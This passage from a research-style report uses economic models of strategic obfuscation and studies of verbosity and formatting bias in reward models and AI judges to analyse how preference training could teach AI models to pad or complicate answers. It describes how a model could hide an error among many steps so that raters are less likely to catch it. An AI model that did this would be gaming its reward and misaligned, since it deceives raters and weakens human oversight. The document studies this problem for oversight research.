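The accuracy that matters is what the rater expects on the question in front of her. Developers could therefore push raters back towards rejecting answers by giving them mostly questions the model often gets wrong, and telling them so. They could also raise $w_v$ by planting known errors and penalising raters who approve them.

### Two answers instead of one

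Raters who compare answers choose between them rather than approving or rejecting a single one. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2019) models two senders competing for a receiver who must choose one of them and needs effort to study their information. If that effort is great enough, she wants to study only one sender closely. If that sender makes his information harder to use, she can study the other instead, choose him if he looks good, and otherwise choose the first without studying him. The first sender's chances don't change, so he gains nothing by hiding information. In equilibrium, both senders can supply as much information as she would have asked for.

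Asriyan and colleagues also find that stronger competition makes products better and simpler, but competition encourages obfuscation in models where obfuscation works by making search harder. Comparing answers may therefore protect raters better than grading them one at a time. This protection requires at least one clear answer, and two answers from the same language model may share a dense style. Jain and Whitmeyer's result also fails when attention takes a small amount of effort, because senders then withhold some information.

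### When the best and the worst news look alike

In the models so far, complexity only gets in the reader's way. But a full proof or a precise diagnosis may be impossible to put simply. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, give a company manager three ways to report news that she must disclose:

- A simple message, which sometimes gets the news across to all investors and otherwise tells them nothing.
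- A complex but informative message, which tells skilled investors everything and unskilled investors nothing.
- An obfuscated message, which only sometimes tells skilled investors the news and never tells the others.

All investors can see whether a message is complex, but only skilled ones can tell information from obfuscation. The manager wants to maximize the share price, which equals investors' average estimate of the firm's value. Some managers cannot choose the format, perhaps because the law prescribes one, and their presence prevents unravelling.

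Suppose half the investors are skilled, a simple message gets through 30% of the time, and an obfuscated message gets through to the skilled half 30% of the time. If the firm is worth 10 more than investors expected, the complex informative message raises their average estimate by 5, the simple one by 3 and the obfuscated one by 1.5, leaving aside what investors infer from the format. If the firm is worth 10 less, the messages lower the estimate by the same amounts. A manager with very good news wants the strongest reaction, so he writes the complex informative message. He obfuscates when the news is very bad because that produces the weakest reaction.

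Managers with middling news write simply. Obfuscation would soften moderately bad news, but skilled investors would recognise it and assume that the news was terrible. Complexity is high when the news is very good or very bad, and low in between. In one equilibrium, which always exists, managers write simply only when the news is mildly bad, so on average investors lower their valuation of a firm that issues a simple report.

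The U-shaped pattern, in which the best and worst news both get complex messages, depends on having enough skilled readers. If a simple message informs the average investor better than a complex one, managers with good news write simply and those with very bad news obfuscate. Almost every rater can follow a simple answer to the jacket question, so the natural prediction there is that right answers will be plain and badly wrong ones elaborate. For a hard proof judged by mathematicians, the best and worst answers could both be long and technical. A researcher who compared only the average length of right and wrong proofs might find no difference, even though the wrong ones were obfuscated. Either pattern also requires the language model to have some internal indication of how good its answer is, since otherwise it cannot match the format to the quality.

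Aghamolla and Smith looked for the U-shaped pattern in 203,749 quarterly company reports from 1994 to 2019. They measured complexity with standard readability scores, such as the Fog index, which counts words per sentence and syllables per word. They used the share price's unusual movement over the three days around the earnings announcement as a proxy for the manager's news. Reports were hardest to read after very good and very bad news, and the pattern was stronger at firms with more institutional investors, whom Aghamolla and Smith treat as skilled. The differences are small, around 0.15 points on a Fog score of about 19.6. Because firms with extreme results may also have more complicated business to report, Aghamolla and Smith controlled for the complexity of analysts' questions to each firm, and the pattern remained.

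Discussing the model in *Strategic Complexity in Disclosure*, Petrov (2023) objects that the investor who is about to buy or sell, not the average investor, sets a share price. This objection is weaker for AI, because a reward model does blend the opinions of skilled and unskilled raters. Petrov also notes that the proportion of skilled readers isn't fixed, since firms can attract or discourage particular investors. Developers can likewise choose which raters they hire.

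By Aghamolla and Smith's numbers, hiring more skilled raters should help, because both kinds of complex message become rarer as the share of skilled readers grows. *When competence hurts* (2017) describes an exception, a model in which the topic may be hard and the sender doesn't know how able the reader is, so a confusing message isn't necessarily bad news. The sender then prefers the noisiest outcomes, and a very able reader can end up knowing less than a slightly less able one.

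### Hiding a point among others, and splitting it up

A rater given a page of claims also has to decide which ones to check. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models a buyer who can examine only a few things closely. In the first version, many sellers compete for her attention. As contacting her becomes cheaper, she at first benefits from having more offers. Then sellers of poor products join in, sorting the offers takes more effort than it is worth, and she chooses at random.

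Persson's second version has a single seller and one product with many aspects. If a good purchase gains the buyer $G$ and a bad one loses her $L$, she buys without further information when the chance of a good purchase exceeds $L/(G+L)$, a threshold of the same form as $w_v/(w_v+w_r)$. The seller tries to explain the product clearly if the buyer would otherwise refuse, but prefers to say nothing if she would otherwise buy, because information could then only change her decision to a refusal.

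If the law forces this second seller to disclose the one fact that matters, he discloses it among many irrelevant ones. A buyer who can examine only two items, and can't tell which one matters, is certain to find it in a list of two but has a 10% chance of finding it in a list of 20. Persson cites an analysis of current accounts at the ten largest American banks, which found that disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages.

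Persson shows that a seller can respond to the obvious remedy, a rule requiring disclosure in a short, standard format, by making the product itself more complicated. For example, a tenant expects a flat to leave her 50 euros a month better off than her alternatives, so a service charge of 120 euros would put her off. The landlord replaces it with twelve separate fees of about 10 euros for parking, laundry and so on, and follows the format rule by listing each one in large, plain type. She has time to look into two, finds that they add 20 euros, and signs the lease because she still seems to be 30 euros ahead. With all twelve fees, she is 70 euros behind.

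The argument holds only if the fees are unrelated, as Persson assumes, so that a tenant who sees one learns nothing about the others. A tenant who had just found two unexpected fees might well suspect more.

In an AI answer, the solution is the product and its presentation is the format. Suppose a developer tells raters to favour short sentences and numbered steps. A language model could meet those criteria with a roundabout solution in 40 clear steps when 5 would be enough. If one step is wrong and the rater has time to check two, she has a 5% chance of finding the error in the 40-step solution, compared with 40% in the 5-step one.

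Presenting the same work better can also fail to make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the screen people use to review the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The new screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the redesign had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

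Persson concludes that regulators may have to control the design of products as well as their descriptions. For a language model, the equivalent would be to reward solutions that leave less to check, such as a shorter program or a proof with fewer steps. Such a reward is harder to specify than a rule about headings, because someone has to know how simple the solution could have been.

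## Do people see through needless complexity?

The receivers in these models draw the right conclusion from everything they see, including a text's complexity. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested whether real people do the same. They recruited 294 people, none older than 25, to play a game at Harvard Business School in which senders could not lie but could make the truth tedious to work out.

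In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the players at random and showed one player in each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer filled the report with that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 therefore showed the secret number itself. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Everyone knew this, and everyone played both roles.

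Milgrom's unravelling argument predicts that senders will show every number above 1 plainly and that receivers will treat any long report as a 1. The argument requires sums hard enough to leave receivers in doubt about the total, since a receiver who always adds correctly has no reason to care about length.

Actual senders used five numbers or fewer only 43% of the time, and fifteen or more 38% of the time. Their choices depended heavily on what they had to report:

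| Secret number | Reports with 5 numbers or fewer | Reports with 15 numbers or more | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 73% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34% | 39% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 9.6 |

Most receivers added correctly, and the median guess was right for every secret number. But the wrong guesses were too high on average. When senders used all twenty numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guesses averaged 4.1. Part of that gap arose because receivers ran out of time on nearly 10% of these reports. The computer then entered a random guess, which is usually too high when the secret number is low. Excluding those cases reduces the average overestimate from 0.66 to 0.48.

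Hiding a low number was profitable. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 could expect about 71% more than under complete unravelling, while senders with a 10 could expect about 4% less. Some senders with low numbers reported them plainly anyway and lost money. These senders also tended to reward plain reports from others by guessing one too high. Jin and colleagues took this as some evidence that they thought plain reporting was the decent thing to do, a restraint that has no equivalent in reinforcement learning.

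### Trusting one's own sum

One possible explanation is that receivers don't realise senders choose long reports when they have something to hide. After the last round, the researchers asked everyone to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. They classed people as naive if their estimate was above the true average for their session, and 12.6% were naive by this measure.

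That is a small share, and on the whole people were too suspicious. They estimated the average for long reports at 2.5, when it was 3.6. Yet when the same people were playing, their guesses for these reports averaged 4.2, which was too high even though they knew that long reports were a bad sign.

Overconfidence could explain this. In some sessions, 160 players also took a paid test with four sums of twenty numbers each, then guessed how many they had got right. Of these players, 33.8% overestimated their score. The players' average prediction for everyone else was almost exactly right, so they were not generally optimistic about arithmetic.

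A receiver who overrates her adding gives too little weight to what the length of the report tells her. Suppose she adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5% of the reports with fifteen or more numbers hid a 7. Players in the test got about 72.5% of their sums right; assume for simplicity that a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers. The chance that the secret number really is 7 is then:

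$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.725}{0.05 \times 0.725 + 0.95 \times 0.275/9} \approx 0.56$$

If the number isn't 7, it is probably much lower, about 3.5 on average. Under the game's payoffs, the receiver's best guess is 6. But if she believes she gets 95% of sums right, the same formula gives a 90% chance that the number is 7, so she guesses 7. She can make this mistake even if she knows exactly how senders behave.

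To separate the two causes, Jin and colleagues built a model of a receiver who starts with a belief about what long reports usually hide, adds the numbers with some error, combines the two and guesses. They took the rate of adding errors from the test, and the rate of careless guessing (7.4%) from how players handled short reports. They could then predict the guesses for long reports without fitting the model to those guesses, first for an unbiased receiver and then with each bias added at its measured size. The table gives the average guess minus the true number, for long reports that receivers answered in time:

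| | Secret numbers 1–3 | Secret numbers 4–7 | Secret numbers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual players | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Unbiased receiver | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| With naivety | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| With overconfidence | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |
| With both | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.89 |

The first column shows that much of the overguessing would happen without bias. A receiver who misjudges a 1 can only guess too high, so arithmetic errors alone help senders with the lowest numbers. The biases matter more for the middle numbers. Unbiased receivers would guess too low for those, which would give senders a reason to report them plainly and let unravelling continue. Actual receivers guessed slightly too high. Overconfidence explains most of the difference between actual and unbiased receivers, and naivety explains very little.

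The evidence for overconfidence is indirect, because the researchers measured it after the game and did not vary it. Before a second set of sums, they told 70 players how often each answer occurred, which should have removed any naivety. These players still guessed too high for the lowest secret numbers. When the number was 1, their guesses were 0.95 too high, compared with 1.33 in the game. The sample was too small to show whether the improvement was real.

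### Thirty rounds of feedback

After every round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff. Receivers' average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. But senders learned too. Those whose secret number was 1 lengthened their reports over the game, from an average of 14.5 numbers to 16.0, while those whose number was 10 shortened theirs from 5.8 to 2.5.

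The researchers also ran five sessions without any feedback, and receivers' errors on long reports were about as large as in the sessions with feedback. By contrast, in the same researchers' earlier experiment, where senders could keep silent but could not make their reports complex, repeated feedback moved players towards unravelling. People apparently learn to distrust silence more easily than their own reading of a difficult message.

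Laziness doesn't explain the errors well. Only 1.6% of players facing a long report answered within eight seconds, and the faster guesses tended to match what players said they suspected about long reports. Players who took longer made larger errors on average, though this may be because harder sums take longer and lead to more mistakes.

### Annual reports and earnings calls

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how complicated a message needed to be. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured the difficulty of American companies' annual reports by their length and by the Fog index, the readability score that Aghamolla and Smith also used:

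$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables})$$

On the Fog index, which measures how hard a text is to read, a text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 14, and scores of 18 or more count as unreadable. In Li's 2006 draft, which covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004, companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores. The effect is statistically significant but small, which is plausible because an annual report states the year's earnings in figures, and difficult prose can't do much to hide them.

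Li found that profits were less likely to last at companies whose reports were hard to read, and the difference was large enough to matter economically. Managers may have been using complex text to hide that a good year was unlikely to be repeated. But the profits may also have been temporary because the company had sold a division or settled a lawsuit, and explaining such events can make a report harder to read. The readability measure is also open to doubt. In *Primacy of Numbers*, Siano and Wysocki found that the quantity of numbers in a company's text largely accounts for earlier links between readability scores and economic outcomes.

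Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate necessary complexity from the rest. They used quarterly conference calls, in which managers read out a presentation and then answer questions from financial analysts. The analysts discuss the same business on the same call but want information to come out, so they have little reason to obfuscate. Their language therefore gives an estimate of how complicated the discussion needs to be. The benchmark comes from a regression:

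$$\text{Fog}_{\text{manager}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Fog}_{\text{analysts}} + \text{business characteristics} + e$$

The business characteristics include the company's size, debt, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring costs. The equation's predicted value is the information component, and the remainder, $e$, is the obfuscation component. Suppose the equation predicts a Fog score of 16 for a manager's presentation. An actual score of 18 would give an obfuscation component of 2, while a score of 15 would give −1, which means the presentation was clearer than the business seemed to require.

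Informative complexity should narrow the gap in knowledge between traders, while obfuscation should widen it. When the gap is wide, the less informed traders become wary, and even small trades move the price. Bushee and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each share's price moved for a given amount of trading. Before they split the Fog score into the two components, shares were harder to trade when the presentation was foggier, but easier to trade when the answers to questions were foggier. After the split, the information component was associated with easier trading and the obfuscation component with harder trading in both parts of the call. Arnold (2018), in a digest of *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, reports a sample of 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011 and a loss of liquidity from obfuscation of as much as 12%. Even at companies that were doing badly, complex language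 was partly informative.

The label "obfuscation" is too strong for the remainder, which contains anything the regression fails to explain, including a manager's habits of speech. Analysts may also pick up a manager's jargon, in which case the benchmark counts some obfuscation as information. Bushee and colleagues reply that mixing the components in this way would make their effects look more alike, so finding opposite effects is reassuring. Their results also held when they compared the same manager across calls.

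Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the same method to almost 30,000 calls. A larger obfuscation component predicted lower earnings growth the following year, and a larger information component predicted higher growth. Analysts revised their forecasts in the right direction in both cases. Investors quickly marked shares down after obfuscation, with no further fall later, but didn't react to informative complexity until analysts' reports appeared.

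The analysts recognized the tactic and could tell that the news was probably bad, but they couldn't tell from this what the news was. In the same working paper, their forecasts were less accurate and varied more from one analyst to another after calls with more obfuscation.

Readers who notice that a text is hard to read can also turn to other sources. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes a study by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which less readable disclosures led investors to rely more on outside information. A possible drawback of clear disclosures is that investors may not check them against anything else.

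### Buyers without analysts

In *Catering to Investors through Security Design* (2017), Célérier and Vallée studied the investment products that banks sell to ordinary savers, who rarely have an analyst to question the bank for them. Jin and colleagues summarise the study as finding that more complex products were more expensive and did their buyers more harm, and that the banks' behaviour was consistent with strategic obfuscation. The complexity is in the product itself, as with the landlord's twelve fees in Persson's model, so a clearer brochure would not remove it. Prices alone can't show why people bought the products, because some may have wanted the complicated terms.

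Another study that Jin and colleagues cite rules out that explanation. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor examined 23,894 employees of one American company, who chose among health plans that differed only in premiums and cost sharing. Most chose a plan that was worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health, a mistake they could make simply by not doing the arithmetic, without anyone hiding anything from them. Their excess spending equalled 24% of the premiums.

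### AI buyers and equivalent contracts

Having a machine do the arithmetic seems an obvious remedy. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, an experiment from November 2026, Ning had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, choose between two invented subscription contracts or refuse both. The model was told what each service was worth to the customer.

Each contract combined a monthly fee, a charge for use above an allowance, a conditional credit and an opening fee. For example, a customer signs up for 12 months and uses 19 units a month. The contract costs 10 a month plus 0.50 for each unit above 10. It also has a credit of 2 a month for using at least 12 units, and an opening fee of 6. The total is 6 + 12 × (10 + 4.50 − 2), or 156.

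Each seller could add a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and choose one of three wordings, none of which changed the price: the terms stated directly, the same terms in a different order, or the terms given as annual amounts and rates per 100 units, which the buyer had to convert. Ning padded the shorter versions with neutral text to give all three the same number of words, so the comparison tests difficulty at a fixed length. The buyer faced all 81 combinations of the two sellers' choices in 48 scenarios, with the offers in both orders.

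A buyer that always calculated correctly would ignore the wording, so sellers would have no reason to pay even a small cost to make it complicated. The actual buyer, a model, made the best choice only 33% of the time with a short limit on its reasoning and 58% with a limit four times as long. When it only had to write the price formulas and a calculator did the rest, it made the best choice 84% of the time. When it received the correct totals but had to compare them itself, it did so 69% of the time.

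Ning then calculated which markups and wordings the sellers would choose against each buyer, using the correlated equilibrium that was worst for the customer. In a correlated equilibrium, neither seller would gain by departing from the pattern of choices. The ranking reversed, with the customer gaining 53 units from the buyer with the correct totals and only 33 from the more accurate buyer with the calculator.

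The calculator buyer was right more often, but some of its remaining mistakes were profitable to sellers. In one scenario, the contracts actually cost 166.8 and 288, but the formulas left out some charges and gave 129 and 162. The buyer took the worse deal even though the calculator's arithmetic was correct. When the rival used reordered wording and a markup of 4, a seller with the same markup earned 28 units with reordered wording, 24 with conversions and 18 with direct wording, so the hardest text was not the most profitable. When the buyer had correct totals, the best reply to the same rival was direct wording with no markup.

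These results come from one small model and artificial contracts, and the sellers' choices were calculated, not observed in real firms. The advantage of supplying the totals held up when Ning fixed the sellers' choices and tried them on 16 new scenarios. It was less certain when Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the choices each time, with a range from −13 to +34. The two buyers also differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the results give a reason to be careful about AI judges, because an average accuracy score doesn't show whether the remaining errors occur where a seller, or a training algorithm, would benefit from them.

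### When the message can also be false

In Jin and colleagues' game, a receiver who added correctly always reached the truth, and every term in Ning's contracts was accurate. But an AI answer can be false as well as complex. A rater can follow every line of the page about the jacket, confirm that 80 plus 20% of 80 is 96, and still be wrong if she doesn't know that the discount applied to the original price.

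This also removes the pressure that drives unravelling. A sender who showed a plain 9 had proved that the number was 9, but an answer that plainly says "96 euros" doesn't prove that the figure is right. Raters therefore can't recognise a right answer just because it is short, and they have less reason to treat a long one as bad news. Jin and colleagues point out that when senders' and receivers' interests conflict strongly, theory makes opposite predictions depending on whether senders can lie. If they can lie freely, even simple messages should carry no information. The conflict is milder in AI training, because right answers win approval too.

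On the other hand, a false answer contains an error that a rater can catch. Taking 20% off 96 euros leaves 76.80, not 80, and that one check is enough to reject the page, however long it is. The game contained no such contradiction. Complexity helps a false answer if it makes the rater less likely to try the decisive check, or if she spends her time confirming true steps.

Of the two biases, overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to raters, since a rater who finds each step plausible may trust her reading as players trusted their sums. Jin and colleagues leave open whether this bias works the same way for difficult language as for addition. Players learned the truth after every round, yet senders could still profit from long reports at the end of the experiment. Raters get less feedback and may never learn whether an answer they approved was right.

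## How strongly do raters and reward models favour long answers, and what does training do with that?

People choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one, though by a modest margin. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer answer won in existing preference datasets, where 50% would mean that length had no connection with winning. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. It won 59.6% of the time in 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the winner.

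Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two models. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winning answers were also more likely to contain lists (39% against 32%) and bold type (7.6% against 4.5%).

These figures include both bias towards long answers and justified preference for them. The difference matters to developers, because the ranking of models on Arena's website shifted noticeably when Arena controlled for length and style.

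Ratings of flawed answers are easier to interpret, because the researcher knows what is wrong with the answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Wu and Aji found that evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too brief or had grammatical mistakes. Some evaluators may have missed the errors, while others may have noticed them but still found a mostly right explanation more useful than a single correct line. The ratings look the same in both cases, although the errors could have been hidden only in the first.

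### GPT-4 as a judge

Developers use AI judges partly because they are cheaper than people. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the cost of one comparison at about $0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated $0.75 for a person. They examined whether GPT-4 shared people's preference for longer answers.

One small language model generated 100 answers to each of three writing tasks, such as a travel blog about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. Contradictory verdicts counted as a draw. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large enough. The pattern differed between the three tasks, so a single correction for word count would not have suited all of them.

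The longer blogs may have been better blogs. Saito and colleagues therefore turned to conversations that human raters had already compared, and checked how often GPT-4 made the same choice. It usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, and agreed much less with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of verbosity bias is the difference between two rates of disagreement:

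$$P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A score of 0.328 means, for example, that if GPT-4 disagreed with 20% of people's choices of a longer answer, it disagreed with about 53% of their choices of a shorter one.

Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do. The score alone isn't enough to show this, because it can be positive even when two judges favour length equally. Suppose a person and a model each independently pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The model will disagree 40% of the time when the person picks the longer answer and 60% of the time when the person picks the shorter one, which gives a score of 0.2. The human raters in these data did tend to choose longer answers, so part of the 0.328 may come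 from disagreement between judges who share a bias.

GPT-4 did not reward every kind of extra length. Saito and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues lengthened list-form answers by repeating items. This fooled GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. Saito and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 gave higher grades to shorter summaries, at least when it graded them one at a time.

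Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers were longer than losing ones by a wider margin when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own, the winning answers averaged 325 words and the losing ones 239, a difference of 36%. Among Chatbot Arena's visitors, the difference was 20%. The two groups judged different answers to different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

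For formatting, Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They collected answers that contained a feature such as bold type, removed the feature and left everything else alone. They made 200 such pairs for each feature and asked several judges and reward models to choose. An indifferent one would choose the formatted version half the time, counting ties as half a win:

| | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
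|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | AI judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX, retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

Some of the preference for lists may be justified, because a list can make an answer easier to read. Choosing the bold version 99% of the time is much harder to justify. GPT-4 sometimes chose a worse answer over a better one because of features such as bold type. *Style Outweighs Substance*, which compared AI judges' verdicts with direct tests of the models they judged, found that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

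Asking the judge to score specific qualities separately may reduce its preference for long answers. In UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the highest average won. The winning answers were only 13% longer than the losing ones. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

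### Reward models in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on WebGPT, one on the Stack Exchange pairs and one on RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote a deliberately good and a deliberately bad reply. For each question, they had each model score eight answers and measured the correlation between score and length. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that scores rise exactly in step with length.

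The 2026 results in *One Bias After Another* are more mixed. Its researchers tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to school maths problems. One is an older model, released in 2023 and built on a language model called DeBERTa. The developers of the other four had selected their training data to remove any preference for verbosity. The wrong answers averaged 184 words throughout. The right answers came in an ordinary version averaging 171 words, which the paper calls concise, and a rewritten version averaging 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer:

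| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model, DeBERTa, favoured verbose answers, while the newer ones scored them lower. When the two answers were about equally long, DeBERTa did no better than chance, so its 83.7% success rate on verbose answers reflects their length rather than their correctness. The researchers confirmed this by removing the direction in each model's internal representation that separates verbose answers from concise ones. DeBERTa's success rate on verbose answers then fell to 46.6%, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%.

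Despite their preference for concise answers, the newer models still chose a verbose right answer over a wrong one more than half the time, and they never had to choose between a concise right answer and a verbose one. Some of the drop may also be justified, because the verbose versions came from a small language model that was told to add explanation and context and may have added clutter or mistakes.

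On other questions, the newer models often still gave longer answers higher scores. The next table shows correlations between score and length. The first column pools answers to many different questions from RewardBench2, a test for reward models, and uses ranks in place of raw values. The other two compare 64 answers to the same question and then average the result over many questions:

| Reward model | Different questions pooled | Same question, general requests | Same question, maths |
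|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The pooled figures are the largest but the least relevant to training. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question, so it doesn't make a score for a recipe comparable with a score for a line of code. If a reward model gives higher scores on questions that need long answers, the pooled correlation will be high even if length doesn't affect its scores within any single question. Developers use the reward model to compare answers to the same question. In those comparisons, three of the four newer models slightly favoured longer answers on general requests, and none favoured longer or shorter answers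 much in maths.

In 2023, longer answers still lost more than a third of the comparisons in each of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. By 2026, whether reward models favoured longer or shorter answers depended on the model and the type of question. The kind of extra words matters too. *One Bias After Another* also tested right answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". This opening made the answers longer, but the five reward models preferred them over wrong answers less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

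### From a small skew to a strong habit

A model trained on people's choices can become much wordier even if they choose the longer answer only 56% to 60% of the time, because each stage of training can strengthen the preference for length from the stage before.

At the first stage, the preference data, WebGPT's raters favoured the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons. If a reward model based its scores only on which answer was longer, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert that percentage into a lead of only 0.23 points for the longer answer.

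In the second stage, the reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, and length is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model predicted those choices correctly 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than always picking the longer answer. If a reward model has learned little besides length, its scores will follow length closely, even if each extra sentence adds only a fraction of a point. This is how scores can have a 0.72 correlation with length when raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

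Singhal and colleagues also recorded how confidently each reward model ranked every pair of answers during training. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, meaning that the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. When it ranked a pair confidently and correctly, the raters had usually preferred the longer answer. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer while the raters had picked the shorter one.

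A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons and removed every answer that contained the feature they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14%) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. When they added 0.7% of pairs favouring bold type, the model chose the bold version 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

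A likely reason is that only the list or the bold type could explain the preferences in the added pairs, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted that pattern. In ordinary preference data, answers differ in many ways, so it would be less clear which difference explained the preference. Even so, FsfairX seems to have learned faint patterns from ordinary data. Exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of the preferred answers in its training data and 15.9% of the rejected ones, and it chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time.

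### Why length is the cheapest way to a higher score

In the third stage, an algorithm adjusts the answering model so that its answers earn higher scores. A model can add a paragraph to almost any answer, but it may lack the knowledge or skill to get more answers right. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about formatting, which models can change more easily than the quality of what they write.

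The algorithm may also magnify small differences in score. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The algorithm then converts each score $R$ into an "advantage", which determines how strongly it encourages or discourages that answer:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{average score in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores in the group}}$$

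In the earlier example of two short answers that score 1 and two long ones that score 2, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the long answers get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. If the long answers scored only 1.2, the average would be 1.1 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. When length is the only difference that affects the reward model's scores, a slight preference for length therefore pushes training towards long answers as strongly as a large one.

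The process also repeats. Suppose the model's answers range from 80 to 120 words and training favours the longest. In the next round they may range from 100 to 140 words, so a 120-word answer is now only average, and training favours still longer ones. Length stops growing when the reward model no longer prefers longer answers, or when the penalty for differing from the original model outweighs the gain in reward.

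Zhang and colleagues saw this effect with formatting. They trained one version of a model in a single round, on 60,000 comparisons of its original answers, and another in three rounds of 20,000, with new answers in each round. After its first round, the second version used about as much bold type and as many lists as the version trained on all 60,000 at once. After the later rounds, it used much more of both.

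Singhal and colleagues followed length through all three stages. They trained models with an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, and measured their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
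| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

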